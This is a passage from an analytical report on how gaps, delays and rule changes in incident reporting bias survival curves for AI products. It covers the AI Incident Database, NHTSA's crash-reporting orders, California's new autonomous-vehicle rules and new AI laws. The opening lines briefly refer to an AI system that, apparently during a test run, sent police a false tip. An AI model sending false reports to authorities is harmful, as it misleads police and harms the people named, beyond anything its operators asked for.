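6. Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, so the tip could qualify. An analyst plotting deployed systems would still have to decide whether a test run counts.

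Without Anthropic's disclosure, the tip would probably have remained one more piece of spam in a police inbox.

If q₁ is the share of incidents that pass the first filter, q₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, the recording probability is

p = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆

The recording probability p is 0.26 if 80% of incidents pass each filter and 0.53 if 90% do. Small advantages at every stage can therefore double the probability that a product's incidents are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues warn that biases at different stages multiply in this way.

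*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly verifiable failures of deployed AI systems. Alerts and routine checks missed 53% of them, which were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Somebody eventually found all 36, so the sample can't show how many failures are never found.

Recorded incidents often can't be attributed to a specific product. *Whose Risks Count?* found no named company in 1,706 of 3,828 recorded incidents of malicious use (45%), so an analyst can't place these on any product's curve. Companies seldom supply the missing information themselves. The companies in the same study reported fewer than 2% of their incidents in their own filings, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found very few official company responses in the AI Incident Database.

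Whether an incident enters the AI Incident Database depends largely on a small group of people. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, although some also run keyword searches. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach the database.

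Some incidents pass all six filters easily, such as Mengesha and colleagues' example of an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. At the other extreme, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

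### What missing incidents do to the curve

Suppose incidents recur as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently at a constant rate h for each unit. Suppose also that each incident enters the database with probability p, regardless of what happened to the others. The probability of exactly k incidents by time t is exp(−ht)(ht)ᵏ/k!, and the probability that the database misses all k is (1 − p)ᵏ. Adding up the cases for every k gives the probability of no recorded incident by time t:

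∑ exp(−ht) × (ht)ᵏ/k! × (1 − p)ᵏ = exp(−ht) × exp(ht(1 − p)) = exp(−pht)

This is the survival function for a constant hazard of ph, so the recorded hazard is the true hazard, h, multiplied by the recording probability, p. On average, a unit's first recorded incident is its 1/p-th incident. If p = 0.2, an average of four unrecorded incidents come before the first recorded one.

For two products, A and B, the ratio of recorded hazards is

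(pA × hA)/(pB × hB) = (hA/hB) × (pA/pB)

Suppose product A has a hazard of 0.04 per month and a recording probability of 0.2, while product B has a hazard of 0.02 and a recording probability of 0.6. The recorded hazards are then 0.008 for A and 0.012 for B. At month 12, the true incident-free shares are 0.62 for A and 0.79 for B, but the recorded curves are at 0.91 and 0.87, so A looks safer even though its true hazard is twice B's. Adding more installations would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

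If both systems' incidents are equally likely to be recorded, the hazard ratio would be right however low that probability is, though both survival curves would be too high. A low recording probability reduces statistical power. Detecting a doubled hazard takes about 65 recorded incidents, which means about 650 actual ones if the recording probability is 0.1.

The cancellation depends on incidents being able to recur. Some can happen to a unit only once, such as the death of a user or the destruction of a robot. If the database misses that one event and the analyst doesn't learn that the unit has gone, the unit looks like a permanent survivor. With F(t) as the true share of units that have had the incident by time t, the recorded curve is

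1 − p × F(t)

and it can never fall below 1 − p. The table compares the two kinds of incident for a true hazard of 0.05 per month and a recording probability of 0.5.

| Month | True incident-free share | Recorded share, recurring incidents | Recorded share, one-off incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

For the one-off incident, the recorded hazard starts at 0.025 and drops to about 0.002 by month 60, although the true hazard never changes. A reader could easily mistake this drop for the product becoming safer with age.

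Hazard ratios also drift. Suppose a second product has half the true hazard and the same recording probability. The first product's recorded hazard is correctly twice the second's at the start, but only about half the second's by month 60, because most of the first product's apparent survivors have already had an incident that went unrecorded. The first product's curve stays below the second's throughout, so in this case the curves are a better guide than the late hazards.

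If the list of deployments shows the day each unit left service, the analyst can censor the unit on that day, and the recorded hazard returns to ph.

Uneven reporting among customers can also make a product seem to improve. Suppose incidents recur at 0.02 per month at every hospital that uses a tool, but half of the hospitals report all their incidents and the other half report none. The recorded hazard starts at 0.010 per month and falls to 0.0076 by month 24, because the hospitals that report gradually leave the at-risk set while those that never report remain in it.

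### Companies and harms differ in how often they reach the database

Vehicle crashes are the clearest example of how reporting can differ between companies. The federal crash reports cover both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. Some send the manufacturer detailed data almost immediately after a crash, while others send little, and their manufacturer may not learn of the crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes because it knows about more of them.

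If two car brands each had 100 reportable crashes, but the first learned of 90 through telemetry and the second learned of 30 from owners, the first would appear three times as dangerous. The duty to report doesn't prevent this, because it applies only once a company receives notice of a crash. The problem should be smaller when comparing two robotaxi fleets. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems typically have many sensors and relatively advanced telemetry, so their operators can generally report crashes promptly and in detail.

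Chatbot companies can also look worse because they monitor more closely. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined incident records, lawsuits and company disclosures into an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI models. They point out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports, for example, grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. These figures don't show whether users' behaviour changed or OpenAI caught a different share of violations.

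Trout and colleagues' index of incidents, divided by an index of use, fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. For the true rate to have stayed the same, the probability of recording an incident would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 value. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, because individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. But high public interest increases reporting, because journalists look for more AI stories. The index has only three yearly values and combines very different kinds of data, so it is weak evidence about either the rate of incidents or the rate of recording.

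News coverage also favours some companies and places. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to securities filings. Much of that share may reflect how widely people use their products. But *Whose Risks Count?* warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, and Our World in Data notes that under-counting is likely in regions with less media coverage. A small supplier may have no recorded incidents only because reporters don't cover it.

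The kind of harm matters even if journalists treat every company alike. With several kinds of incident, each with its own rate hₖ and recording probability pₖ, the recorded hazard is

∑ pₖ × hₖ, over all kinds of incident k

Suppose the database records 90% of serious incidents and 2% of minor ones. Product A has 0.001 serious and 0.039 minor incidents per month, and product B has 0.002 serious and 0.018 minor ones. A has twice as many incidents in total, but its recorded hazard is lower, at 0.0017 per month against B's 0.0022. This happens even if neither company hides anything, because B has more serious incidents, which are more likely to make the news.

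Limiting the curve to serious incidents removes this distortion. The recorded ratio is then one half, the same as the true ratio for serious incidents. However, the curve is then based on fewer incidents and leaves out minor harm.

Coverage of a given harm can also change over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, finds that some risks have become more visible in the news relative to others. If two products entered service in different years, their incidents at the same product age may therefore differ in how likely they are to be recorded, even without a change in the law.

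### A check against California's collision reports

Estimating the probability that an incident is recorded requires a second, more complete source. For automated vehicles, California's mandatory collision reports are the obvious candidate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month.

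The researchers report 85 months of overlapping data, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had between zero and four vehicle incidents a month, while the California filings had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database's counts by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with the database two months behind the filings. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

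Abraham and colleagues also sorted every month into one of six phases according to the level and trend of the counts. The phases range from no evidence of incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare and mitigated. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

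A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from the database about which phase the California filings would indicate.

Part of the disagreement comes from sparse data. The database had no vehicle incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were in the "no evidence" phase. The California series was never in that phase, so the two sources could agree in at most 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, or 33%, compared with about 21% expected by chance. That is still poor agreement, but better than the headline figure.

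Low counts also hold down the correlation. Suppose California had an average of 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each had the same 6% chance of entering the database. This would give 0.6 incidents a month, the database's actual average. With μ as the mean number of collisions and σ as its standard deviation, the expected correlation is

√[pσ²/(pσ² + (1 − p)μ)] = √[1.5/(1.5 + 9.4)] ≈ 0.37

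So a constant recording probability, which would not change a hazard ratio, could still produce a weak correlation between monthly counts. The measured correlation of 0.123 is lower, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.33 if the months are independent. The two sources also count different things. The database includes some incidents from outside California and some involving Tesla's driver assistance, while the state's filings include collisions too minor for journalists to cover.

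For a survival curve, the firmer finding is that a collision is unlikely to be recorded in the database. Abraham and colleagues had 793 California collision reports and 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, some of them from before 2019. Even if all 75 were California collisions, the database would hold fewer than one in ten of those reported. A vehicle with no record in the database could easily have had several collisions.

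The comparison also undermines any interpretation of the curve's shape. After Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions in the California filings fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average level of vehicle incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute this increase, which was not statistically significant, to a surge in media coverage. If attention does make incidents more likely to be recorded just after a serious crash, every other vehicle then in service will appear more dangerous during that period.

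The study doesn't show whether the database would rank two companies wrongly. That depends on the ratio of their recording probabilities, pA/pB, which a comparison of monthly totals can't estimate. An analyst would have to match individual collisions in the filings to entries in the database. If the database held 20 of one company's 400 collisions and 30 of another's 300, the recording probabilities would be 5% and 10%, and the second company's recorded hazard would be inflated twofold relative to the first's. The filings are a better source than the news database for California test vehicles, but the match would show how unequal news coverage can be.

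Most AI products have no mandatory incident record to check a database against, but an analyst can compare two incomplete databases, a method known as capture-recapture. If 30 of the 50 incidents in one database also appear in another, the second records about 60% of all incidents, provided that the two collect incidents independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't meet this condition because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, their sources overlap substantially. An incident that made enough news to enter one is more likely to enter the other, so the method would overestimate the share of incidents recorded.

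### Why recent deployments look incident-free

The false police tip took 83 days to become public. An analyst who copied an incident database on 1 October 2026 would not have found it, although it happened in July. Reporting delay leaves out some incidents from the period just before the freeze date, and that period is a larger share of a new product's record than of an old one's.

Suppose two products both have a hazard of 0.02 per month, and every incident takes exactly three months to appear in the database. Product A entered service 24 months before the freeze date and product B six months before it. The database is missing A's incidents from months 21 to 24 and B's from months 3 to 6. Dividing recorded incidents by the apparent time at risk gives a hazard of 0.018 for A and 0.010 for B. B looks much safer only because it is newer, with its curve at 0.94 at month six and A's at 0.89.

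This is the reverse of right truncation, which makes new products seem to fail quickly.

The delay between an incident and its entry in the AI Incident Database has two parts. The first is the time until someone publishes a report, which the database charts in the "Reporting Lag" view listed on its *Apps and Summaries* page. The second is the time until an editor adds the incident, which can be long after the first article about it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's totals for past years keep changing. The database's *Editorial and Research Guide* lets editors add a note explaining a long gap between an incident and its entry, but doesn't require one.

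Delay can also put the wrong date on an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the date a harm began with the date a database gave it, for incidents where both could be established. The database's date was later by a median of 117 days, so using it would lengthen half of these times to incident by at least that much. For a quarter of the incidents, the gap was at least 485 days.

Abraham and colleagues measured the first part of the delay for two kinds of incident:

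| | Automated vehicles | Deepfakes, after 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | About 17 days, from the fitted distribution | 1 day |
| Mean delay | 170 days | 17 days |
| Period over which they corrected recent counts | 6 months | 4 months |

For vehicles, reporting delays were fitted with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The mean was 2.84 and the standard deviation 2.59 on the log scale, so half of the reports would appear within about 17 days, while a few would take years. For deepfakes after 2021, 97.7% of recorded incidents appeared within four months. If these figures include follow-up articles about the same event, they overstate the delay to the first report.

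### Correcting for the delay

The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. This share is G(u), the probability that a report appears within time u of the incident. If a fifth of incidents appear within a month, the analyst multiplies the latest month's count by five. Abraham and colleagues allowed corrections of up to fivefold for deepfakes.

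Such a large correction also multiplies the random error. With two recorded incidents, the estimate would be ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 36. The correction doesn't help with a new product that has no recorded incidents, because the estimate would still be zero.

A survival analysis can handle a clean record better by changing what it means. For a unit deployed τ months before the freeze date, the probability of having no recorded incident is

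1 − ∫₀^τ f(t) × G(τ − t) dt

where f(t) is the probability density of the time to the first incident. An analyst can choose the hazard that best fits both these probabilities and the recorded incidents. If reports appeared instantly, G would always be 1 and the expression would reduce to S(τ), the ordinary treatment of a right-censored unit. With the three-month delay in the example, it becomes S(τ − 3). A unit of product B with no record after six months then counts as incident-free for only three, and the estimated hazards of both products return to 0.02.

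A simpler option is to end observation early enough that nearly all reports have arrived, and to ignore any later incidents. Moving the cutoff back four months would be enough for deepfakes, but the right period for vehicles depends on which of Abraham and colleagues' figures the analyst trusts. They chose six months because it covered 95% of the delays they observed, but their fitted distribution puts only 82% of delays within six months and takes more than three years to reach 95%. Moving the cutoff back that far would discard most of the useful data about current products.

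The delays are also right-truncated, so a simple tally of recorded delays will make reporting look faster than it is. The backwards version of the Kaplan-Meier calculation, with the delay in place of the time to incident, can correct this. Corrections of this kind don't add incidents that never reach the database.

One delay distribution may not suit both products. A company that publishes its failures within a week will have a fuller recent record than one that takes three months, so the analyst needs a separate G for each. Delays also change over time. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to enter the record, and Abraham and colleagues recommend models that let the delay distribution shift with editorial practice and regulation.

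## What happens to the curves when reporting rules change?

A change in reporting rules can suddenly make the same incident more or less likely to enter a database. Products released at different times are at different ages when the rules change, so their curves can differ even if the products are equally safe.

Suppose two robotaxi fleets both have a true hazard of 0.05 per month. A new rule raises the recording probability from 0.2 to 0.8 on a single date. Fleet A entered service 24 months before that date and fleet B on the date itself. If incidents can recur, the recorded hazard is the true hazard multiplied by the recording probability. That gives 0.01 per month for A's first 24 months and 0.04 for B's. The shares of cars with no recorded incident after 24 months of service are

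A: exp(−0.01 × 24) = 0.787

B: exp(−0.04 × 24) = 0.383

The true share is exp(−0.05 × 24), or 0.301, for both. If B's true hazard were half of A's, its recorded hazard would still be twice A's. B would look safer only if its true hazard were less than a quarter of A's.

Adding more cars makes the estimates more precise but does not correct their bias. With 1,000 cars in each fleet, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.76 to 0.81 for A and from 0.35 to 0.41 for B, and neither includes 0.301. The log-rank test would correctly reject its null hypothesis, which for these data is that the recorded hazards are equal at every age. About 20 cars in each fleet would give an 80% chance of a significant result.

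The rule change also distorts the shape of A's own curve. Its recorded hazard quadruples at month 24, which an engineer could mistake for wear, and the curve drops from 0.787 to 0.301 over the next 24 months.

The mistake is even easier to make if cars enter service gradually, because they are then at different ages when the reporting rules change. Suppose an operator adds cars at a steady rate over the 24 months before the change, and the analyst follows each car for at least 24 months. The recorded hazard then rises smoothly with the cars' age, from 0.010 at the start to 0.024 at month 12 and 0.040 at month 24. If the recording probability fell instead, the cars would seem to become safer as they aged.

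Two fleets that entered service on the same day would be the same age when the reporting rules changed. If the rules applied equally to both, the ratio of their recorded hazards would still be correct.

### The federal crash order since 2021

The US regulator NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times, twice changing what companies must report. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covered crashes on public roads in which automated driving or driver assistance was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and an amendment that August left its substance unchanged.

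NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on 15 May 2023, and the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced it on 16 June 2025. The table shows how long a company has to report each kind of crash after learning of it.

| | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
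| Vulnerable road user involved but not struck | 1 day | 1 day | Only if the crash qualifies on other grounds |
| Air bag deployed | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed, automated driving | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed, driver assistance | 1 day | 5 days | Only if the crash qualifies on other grounds |
| Other crashes, automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, above a damage threshold or if the car hit something |
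| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report |

These outcomes have been reportable throughout for both automated driving and driver assistance: a death, transport to hospital, an air bag deployment and a vulnerable road user being struck. For automated driving, a tow-away has also been reportable throughout. NHTSA has also kept the same basic definition of a crash.

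The reporting rule has changed slightly even for these outcomes. In 2023 NHTSA defined "engaged" to include attempts to switch the system on, even if the system rejected them. A fatal crash 20 seconds after a failed attempt therefore counts under the later versions of the rule, but a company could have left it out under the first.

Companies may also have changed their practice on a different date from the one on the order. Walters and Watkins (2023) note in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that the 2023 version included some changes NHTSA had already agreed to informally and others it already required in practice. The curve could therefore have changed direction before May 2023.

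The largest change for robotaxis came in June 2025. Until then, companies had to report any crash with automated driving on, however slight the damage. Now, if a crash meets none of the more serious criteria, they must report it only if they expect more than $1,000 of property damage, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. If another driver bumps into a robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it.

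NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, because it had found that minor bumps were less likely to give investigators useful information. Under the current rules, it expects companies to report about 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year, of which 2,615 (48%) would fall into the less serious monthly category, where the new threshold applies.

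Suppose an operator had 100 reportable crashes a year under the 2023 rules, and 30 of them were low-cost collisions in which its car was struck. Under the 2025 rules, it would report only the other 70. A fleet that launched in July 2025 would therefore have a recorded crash rate 30% lower in its first year than an identical fleet that launched in July 2023. The newer fleet would look safer, which is the opposite of the two-fleet example.

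The threshold can also distort a comparison between fleets of the same age. One company's cars might brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind, while another's might hit parked cars. If the crashes all cause less than $1,000 of damage, only the second company has to report them. NHTSA acknowledges that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but it still receives reports of such crashes if they are serious enough.

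### Companies, duplicates and data files

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served, and each must report crashes it learns of ten days or more after being served. The carmaker Rivian, for example, appears on the April 2023 list but not on the June 2021 one. Rivian didn't have to report crashes it learned of before it was served, so a curve for its cars could be flat in the early months for that reason alone. The list also gets shorter when companies close or merge. It had 106 companies in May 2026, down from about 114 on the previous list.

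Ending duplicate reports has a different effect. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that a vehicle's operator and the developer of its driving system might both have reported the same crash. An analyst who counted these reports as two crashes would overstate the total before June 2025 and then see a drop unrelated to safety. A first-incident curve for individual vehicles would not change, provided both reports identified the same vehicle and month, because a second report of the first crash doesn't change its date.

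Before June 2025, a company with no new crashes or updates had to confirm that to NHTSA each month. That requirement has ended, so a month without a report can now mean either that nothing reportable happened or that the company failed to file.

NHTSA publishes reports filed since 16 June 2025 separately from older ones, so anyone following a robotaxi across the change has to join two sets of files. The public files give only the month and year of each crash, so an analyst can't tell whether a crash dated June 2025 happened before or after the new rules took effect. The filing date doesn't settle this either, because a company that learned of a minor crash on 3 June could file its monthly report as late as 15 July.

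Some crashes are also in the wrong category. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. NHTSA is working with them to correct this. It has also begun sorting crashes in its charts by the system that was engaged, rather than the system the vehicle was equipped with. A car with both systems could move from one group to the other without any change in its record.

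NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a programme to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards for products. In 2026, however, NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it could make trends harder to compare with earlier versions. The current order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which could change the criteria again.

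### California replaces disengagements

California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed which events a curve can count when it adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, immobilizations and hard braking. The rules also require mileage figures and broaden collision reporting, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

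California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For test vehicles, such a problem counts as a system failure only if the test driver takes over in response.

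No single conversion factor can join the two series, because companies differ in how cautious their drivers are. Suppose company X's test drivers take over 100 times per 100,000 miles, including 10 times after a system failure, while company Y's take over 40 times, including 20 after a system failure. Even though neither company has changed, X's rate goes from two and a half times Y's in the old data, which count every takeover, to half of Y's in the new data, which count only takeovers after a system failure.

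Hong and colleagues compared Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox using the old disengagement reports, so an analyst can't extend their comparison with the new reports, which record system failures. A vehicle's first system failure may come long after its first disengagement, so combining the two series as though they recorded the same event would probably make vehicles that entered testing after the change look more reliable than earlier ones.

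What a company must report now depends on its permit. The table summarises the requirements in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Event or measure | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within 5 days or monthly | Within 5 days or monthly | Within 5 days or monthly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No report | Quarterly, mainly for cars whose driver must be ready to take over |
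| Immobilizations | No report | Monthly | Quarterly, mainly for cars that need no driver |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No report |

A robotaxi can therefore pass through three reporting regimes without any further change in the law. While it has a test driver, its company reports system failures. When driverless testing starts, the company stops reporting those and begins reporting immobilizations, which are breakdowns or stoppages that need manual intervention. After deployment, the hard-braking reports stop too, so a fall in recorded hard braking at that point would show only that the permit had changed.

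Manufacturers of privately owned cars for non-commercial use must report each system failure or immobilization, but they don't have to give the date or the vehicle's identification number. So an analyst can count these events but can't plot time to incident for individual vehicles.

The collision series has also changed, because California's new reports follow the June 2025 federal order. If the department applies the federal threshold as written, the state's records no longer include some minor bumps that they used to include. The total could still rise because of the broader reporting the department describes, so an analyst needs to separate new kinds of vehicle from old ones before interpreting the trend.

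The new data series also began at different times. Collision reporting changed immediately, monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Since 1 July, companies have also had to send the department any notice a police officer issues for an alleged traffic violation by an automated vehicle. These notices are another public record of vehicle behaviour that did not exist for older fleets.

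### News databases have rules too

The inclusion rules for databases built from news reports change without a new law, and the date of the change can be harder to find. According to Paeth and colleagues, the AI Incident Database's editors have developed their guidelines over several years in response to new technologies and harms. An editor's decision about what to include affects a curve in the same way as a regulator's reporting threshold.

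One such decision is what counts as an incident. The database counts near harms, such as Uber's automated cars running red lights, as incidents. It has a separate category, "issues", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Paeth and colleagues plan to align this category with the OECD's "hazards". If that moved some near harms from incidents to hazards, products released afterwards would have fewer recorded incidents. Applying the new rule to old records too would avoid a break at the date of the change, but it would alter curves that researchers had already published.

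How a database groups events into records affects how many incidents a product appears to have. One record about a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covers more than a dozen fatal crashes, because readers often cannot tell individual crashes apart in reports of this kind. The database's team has proposed a category of "variants" for repeated incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system.

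The date of a product's first incident would be the same whether editors recorded similar incidents separately or grouped them. Later incidents would be affected, however. Suppose editors give separate records to the first ten crashes of a car model, then start grouping later crashes with the same cause. Cars sold after the switch would seem to have almost no crashes of their own, and the mean cumulative number of incidents would flatten even if crashes continued at the same rate.

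Editors can also add incidents long after they happened, as they did with the cluster of records from Kosovo. Suppose the database has recorded 10% of a product's 2023 incidents by the end of 2024, and a later search raises the share to 30%. An analyst who copies the database after the search will find three times as many incidents for 2023. If nobody does a similar search for a rival, the product will look worse than the rival because of the editors' choice of topic.

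When a search adds past incidents to a database, they appear at their original dates, so the early part of an older product's curve falls. This doesn't create a break at the date of the search, as a new rule for future reports would at its start date. Two researchers studying the same product over the same period can get different curves if they copied the database on different days.

Automated collection can change a series too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that the OECD monitor began crawling news coverage in 2023 and adopted its present method in November 2024. If the OECD replaced the language model that sorts events, the new model could count different events as incidents even if the written definition stayed the same. Using the new model only for new articles would leave a break in the series at the changeover,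 so reprocessing all the old articles with it would make the series more consistent.

### New legal duties to report AI incidents

Reporting duties for AI systems other than vehicles are much newer. When Wei and Heim wrote in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandates for general-purpose AI, and measures in California and New York were still bills. China's 2023 regulation requires companies to report illegal content to the government. The duties in the European Union, California and New York cover serious incidents, but they differ in who must report and what the public will see.

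| Law | Start | Who must report | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No public file of individual reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No public file of individual reports |
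| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Annual reports by a state office |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Before marking a break in a curve at the date these requirements take effect, an analyst needs to check which date applies to each kind of product.

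Even if every company complied, the thresholds would subject some products to reporting duties and not others. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally fall under the European duty but not the Californian one. Under New York's revenue test, a small developer's incidents may start to enter official files only once the company has grown, which would make its products seem to become more dangerous with age.

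These laws will mainly change the curves that regulators can draw. Suppose California officials compared a model released in July 2025 with one released in January 2026. They would have no SB 53 reports for the older model's first six months but should have them for the newer model from its first day. The newer model could look worse for the same reason as fleet B. Outsiders couldn't check the comparison, because SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public-records law, and an anonymised summary can't provide dates for a named product.

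The effect on public databases is harder to predict. A company that has already told a regulator about an incident may be more willing to publish an account of it. But Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting voluntarily. A new law could therefore make regulators' records more complete while reducing the number of incidents in public databases.

### Which way each change bends a curve

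A rule change affects a curve by changing the probability that an incident is recorded, which event is counted, or when a report appears. The table gives the usual direction of each effect, assuming the products' true hazards stay the same.

| Change | Example | Effect on the recorded curve | Newer product compared with an older one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Federal $1,000 rule | Falls more slowly after the change | Looks safer |
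| Lower threshold | Counting near misses as well as harm | Falls faster after the change | Looks more dangerous |
| Wider definition | Failed attempts to engage a driving system | Falls slightly faster after the change | Looks slightly more dangerous |
| Different event | Disengagements replaced by system failures | The two parts can't be joined | Could look better or worse |
| More companies must report | Rivian's addition to the federal list | Falls faster for the added company | Looks more dangerous if its maker is newly covered |
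| One report per crash | Federal rule since June 2025 | First-incident curve unchanged; totals fall if duplicates were counted | Looks safer on totals |
| Longer deadline | One day extended to five | Too high just before the freeze date | Looks slightly safer |
| Reports become public | A regulator opens its files | Falls faster in public data from the first date covered | Looks more dangerous if older reports stay closed |
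| Old incidents added later | A search through past coverage | Early part of the curve moves down | Looks safer if the search covers only older products |

A longer reporting deadline affects the curve only temporarily, because a new copy of the data will include the late reports once they arrive. Four extra days make little difference, but a quarterly schedule can leave out three months of events. A higher reporting threshold has a lasting effect, because companies never report the incidents that fall below it.

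One amendment can also change the rules differently for different products. The June 2025 order removed low-cost collisions from the robotaxi data but kept crashes in which a vehicle was towed. For driver assistance, it removed crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. A carmaker with many such crashes would see its recorded rate fall, while a robotaxi company with the same pattern would see no change.

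## Can the effect of a rule change be removed?

Every method of removing a rule change's effect needs an assumption about how the change affected recording. The two robotaxi fleets in the earlier example had the same true hazard of 0.05 per month, but fleet A entered service 24 months before the recording probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8, and fleet B entered on the day it rose. After 24 months of service, fleet A's recorded curve was at 0.787 and fleet B's was at 0.383.

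### Recoding to a common definition

The simplest correction is to count only incidents that were reportable under every version of the rules. Suppose the recording probability rose only because the new rule covers more kinds of crash. A quarter of B's recorded incidents would then have counted under the old rule. Keeping only those lowers B's recorded hazard from 0.04 to 0.01, the same as A's, and puts both curves at 0.787. This makes the comparison fair, but both curves are still far above the true 0.301, and the analyst has discarded three quarters of B's recorded incidents.

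After the federal amendment of June 2025, Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its rate of crashes involving any property damage or injury with the human rate, because the new rule treats low-cost crashes differently depending on which vehicle struck the other. It kept four outcomes that it expects the amendment not to affect: air bag deployments, reported injuries, serious injuries and police-reported crashes.

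Air bag deployments are the safest of these, because they have been reportable throughout. Minor injuries are less certain, because NHTSA's description of the current order doesn't list an injury without a hospital visit as a separate reporting criterion. A company might not have to report such an injury if another driver hit its car and caused under $1,000 of damage.

A common definition also can't be applied to old reports that lack the information it requires. Transport to hospital has been reportable since 2021, but the injury field gave only the severity until June 2025, when NHTSA added whether the injury required hospital treatment.

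*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combines the old and new federal files into 2,450 distinct crashes involving automated driving. The table shows how many meet each of three strict definitions, which are similar but not identical to the criteria in force throughout. "Injury" here means at least a suspected minor injury.

| Definition | 2021–2024 (828 crashes) | 2025–2026 (1,622 crashes) | All years |
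|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, air bag or any vehicle towed | 243 (29%) | 809 (50%) | 1,052 (43%) |
| Injury, air bag or other vehicle towed | 119 (14%) | 265 (16%) | 384 (16%) |
| Injury or air bag | 103 (12%) | 216 (13%) | 319 (13%) |

The strictest definition excludes 87% of the crashes, so an analyst who needs 65 incidents to detect a doubled hazard would have to start with about 500.

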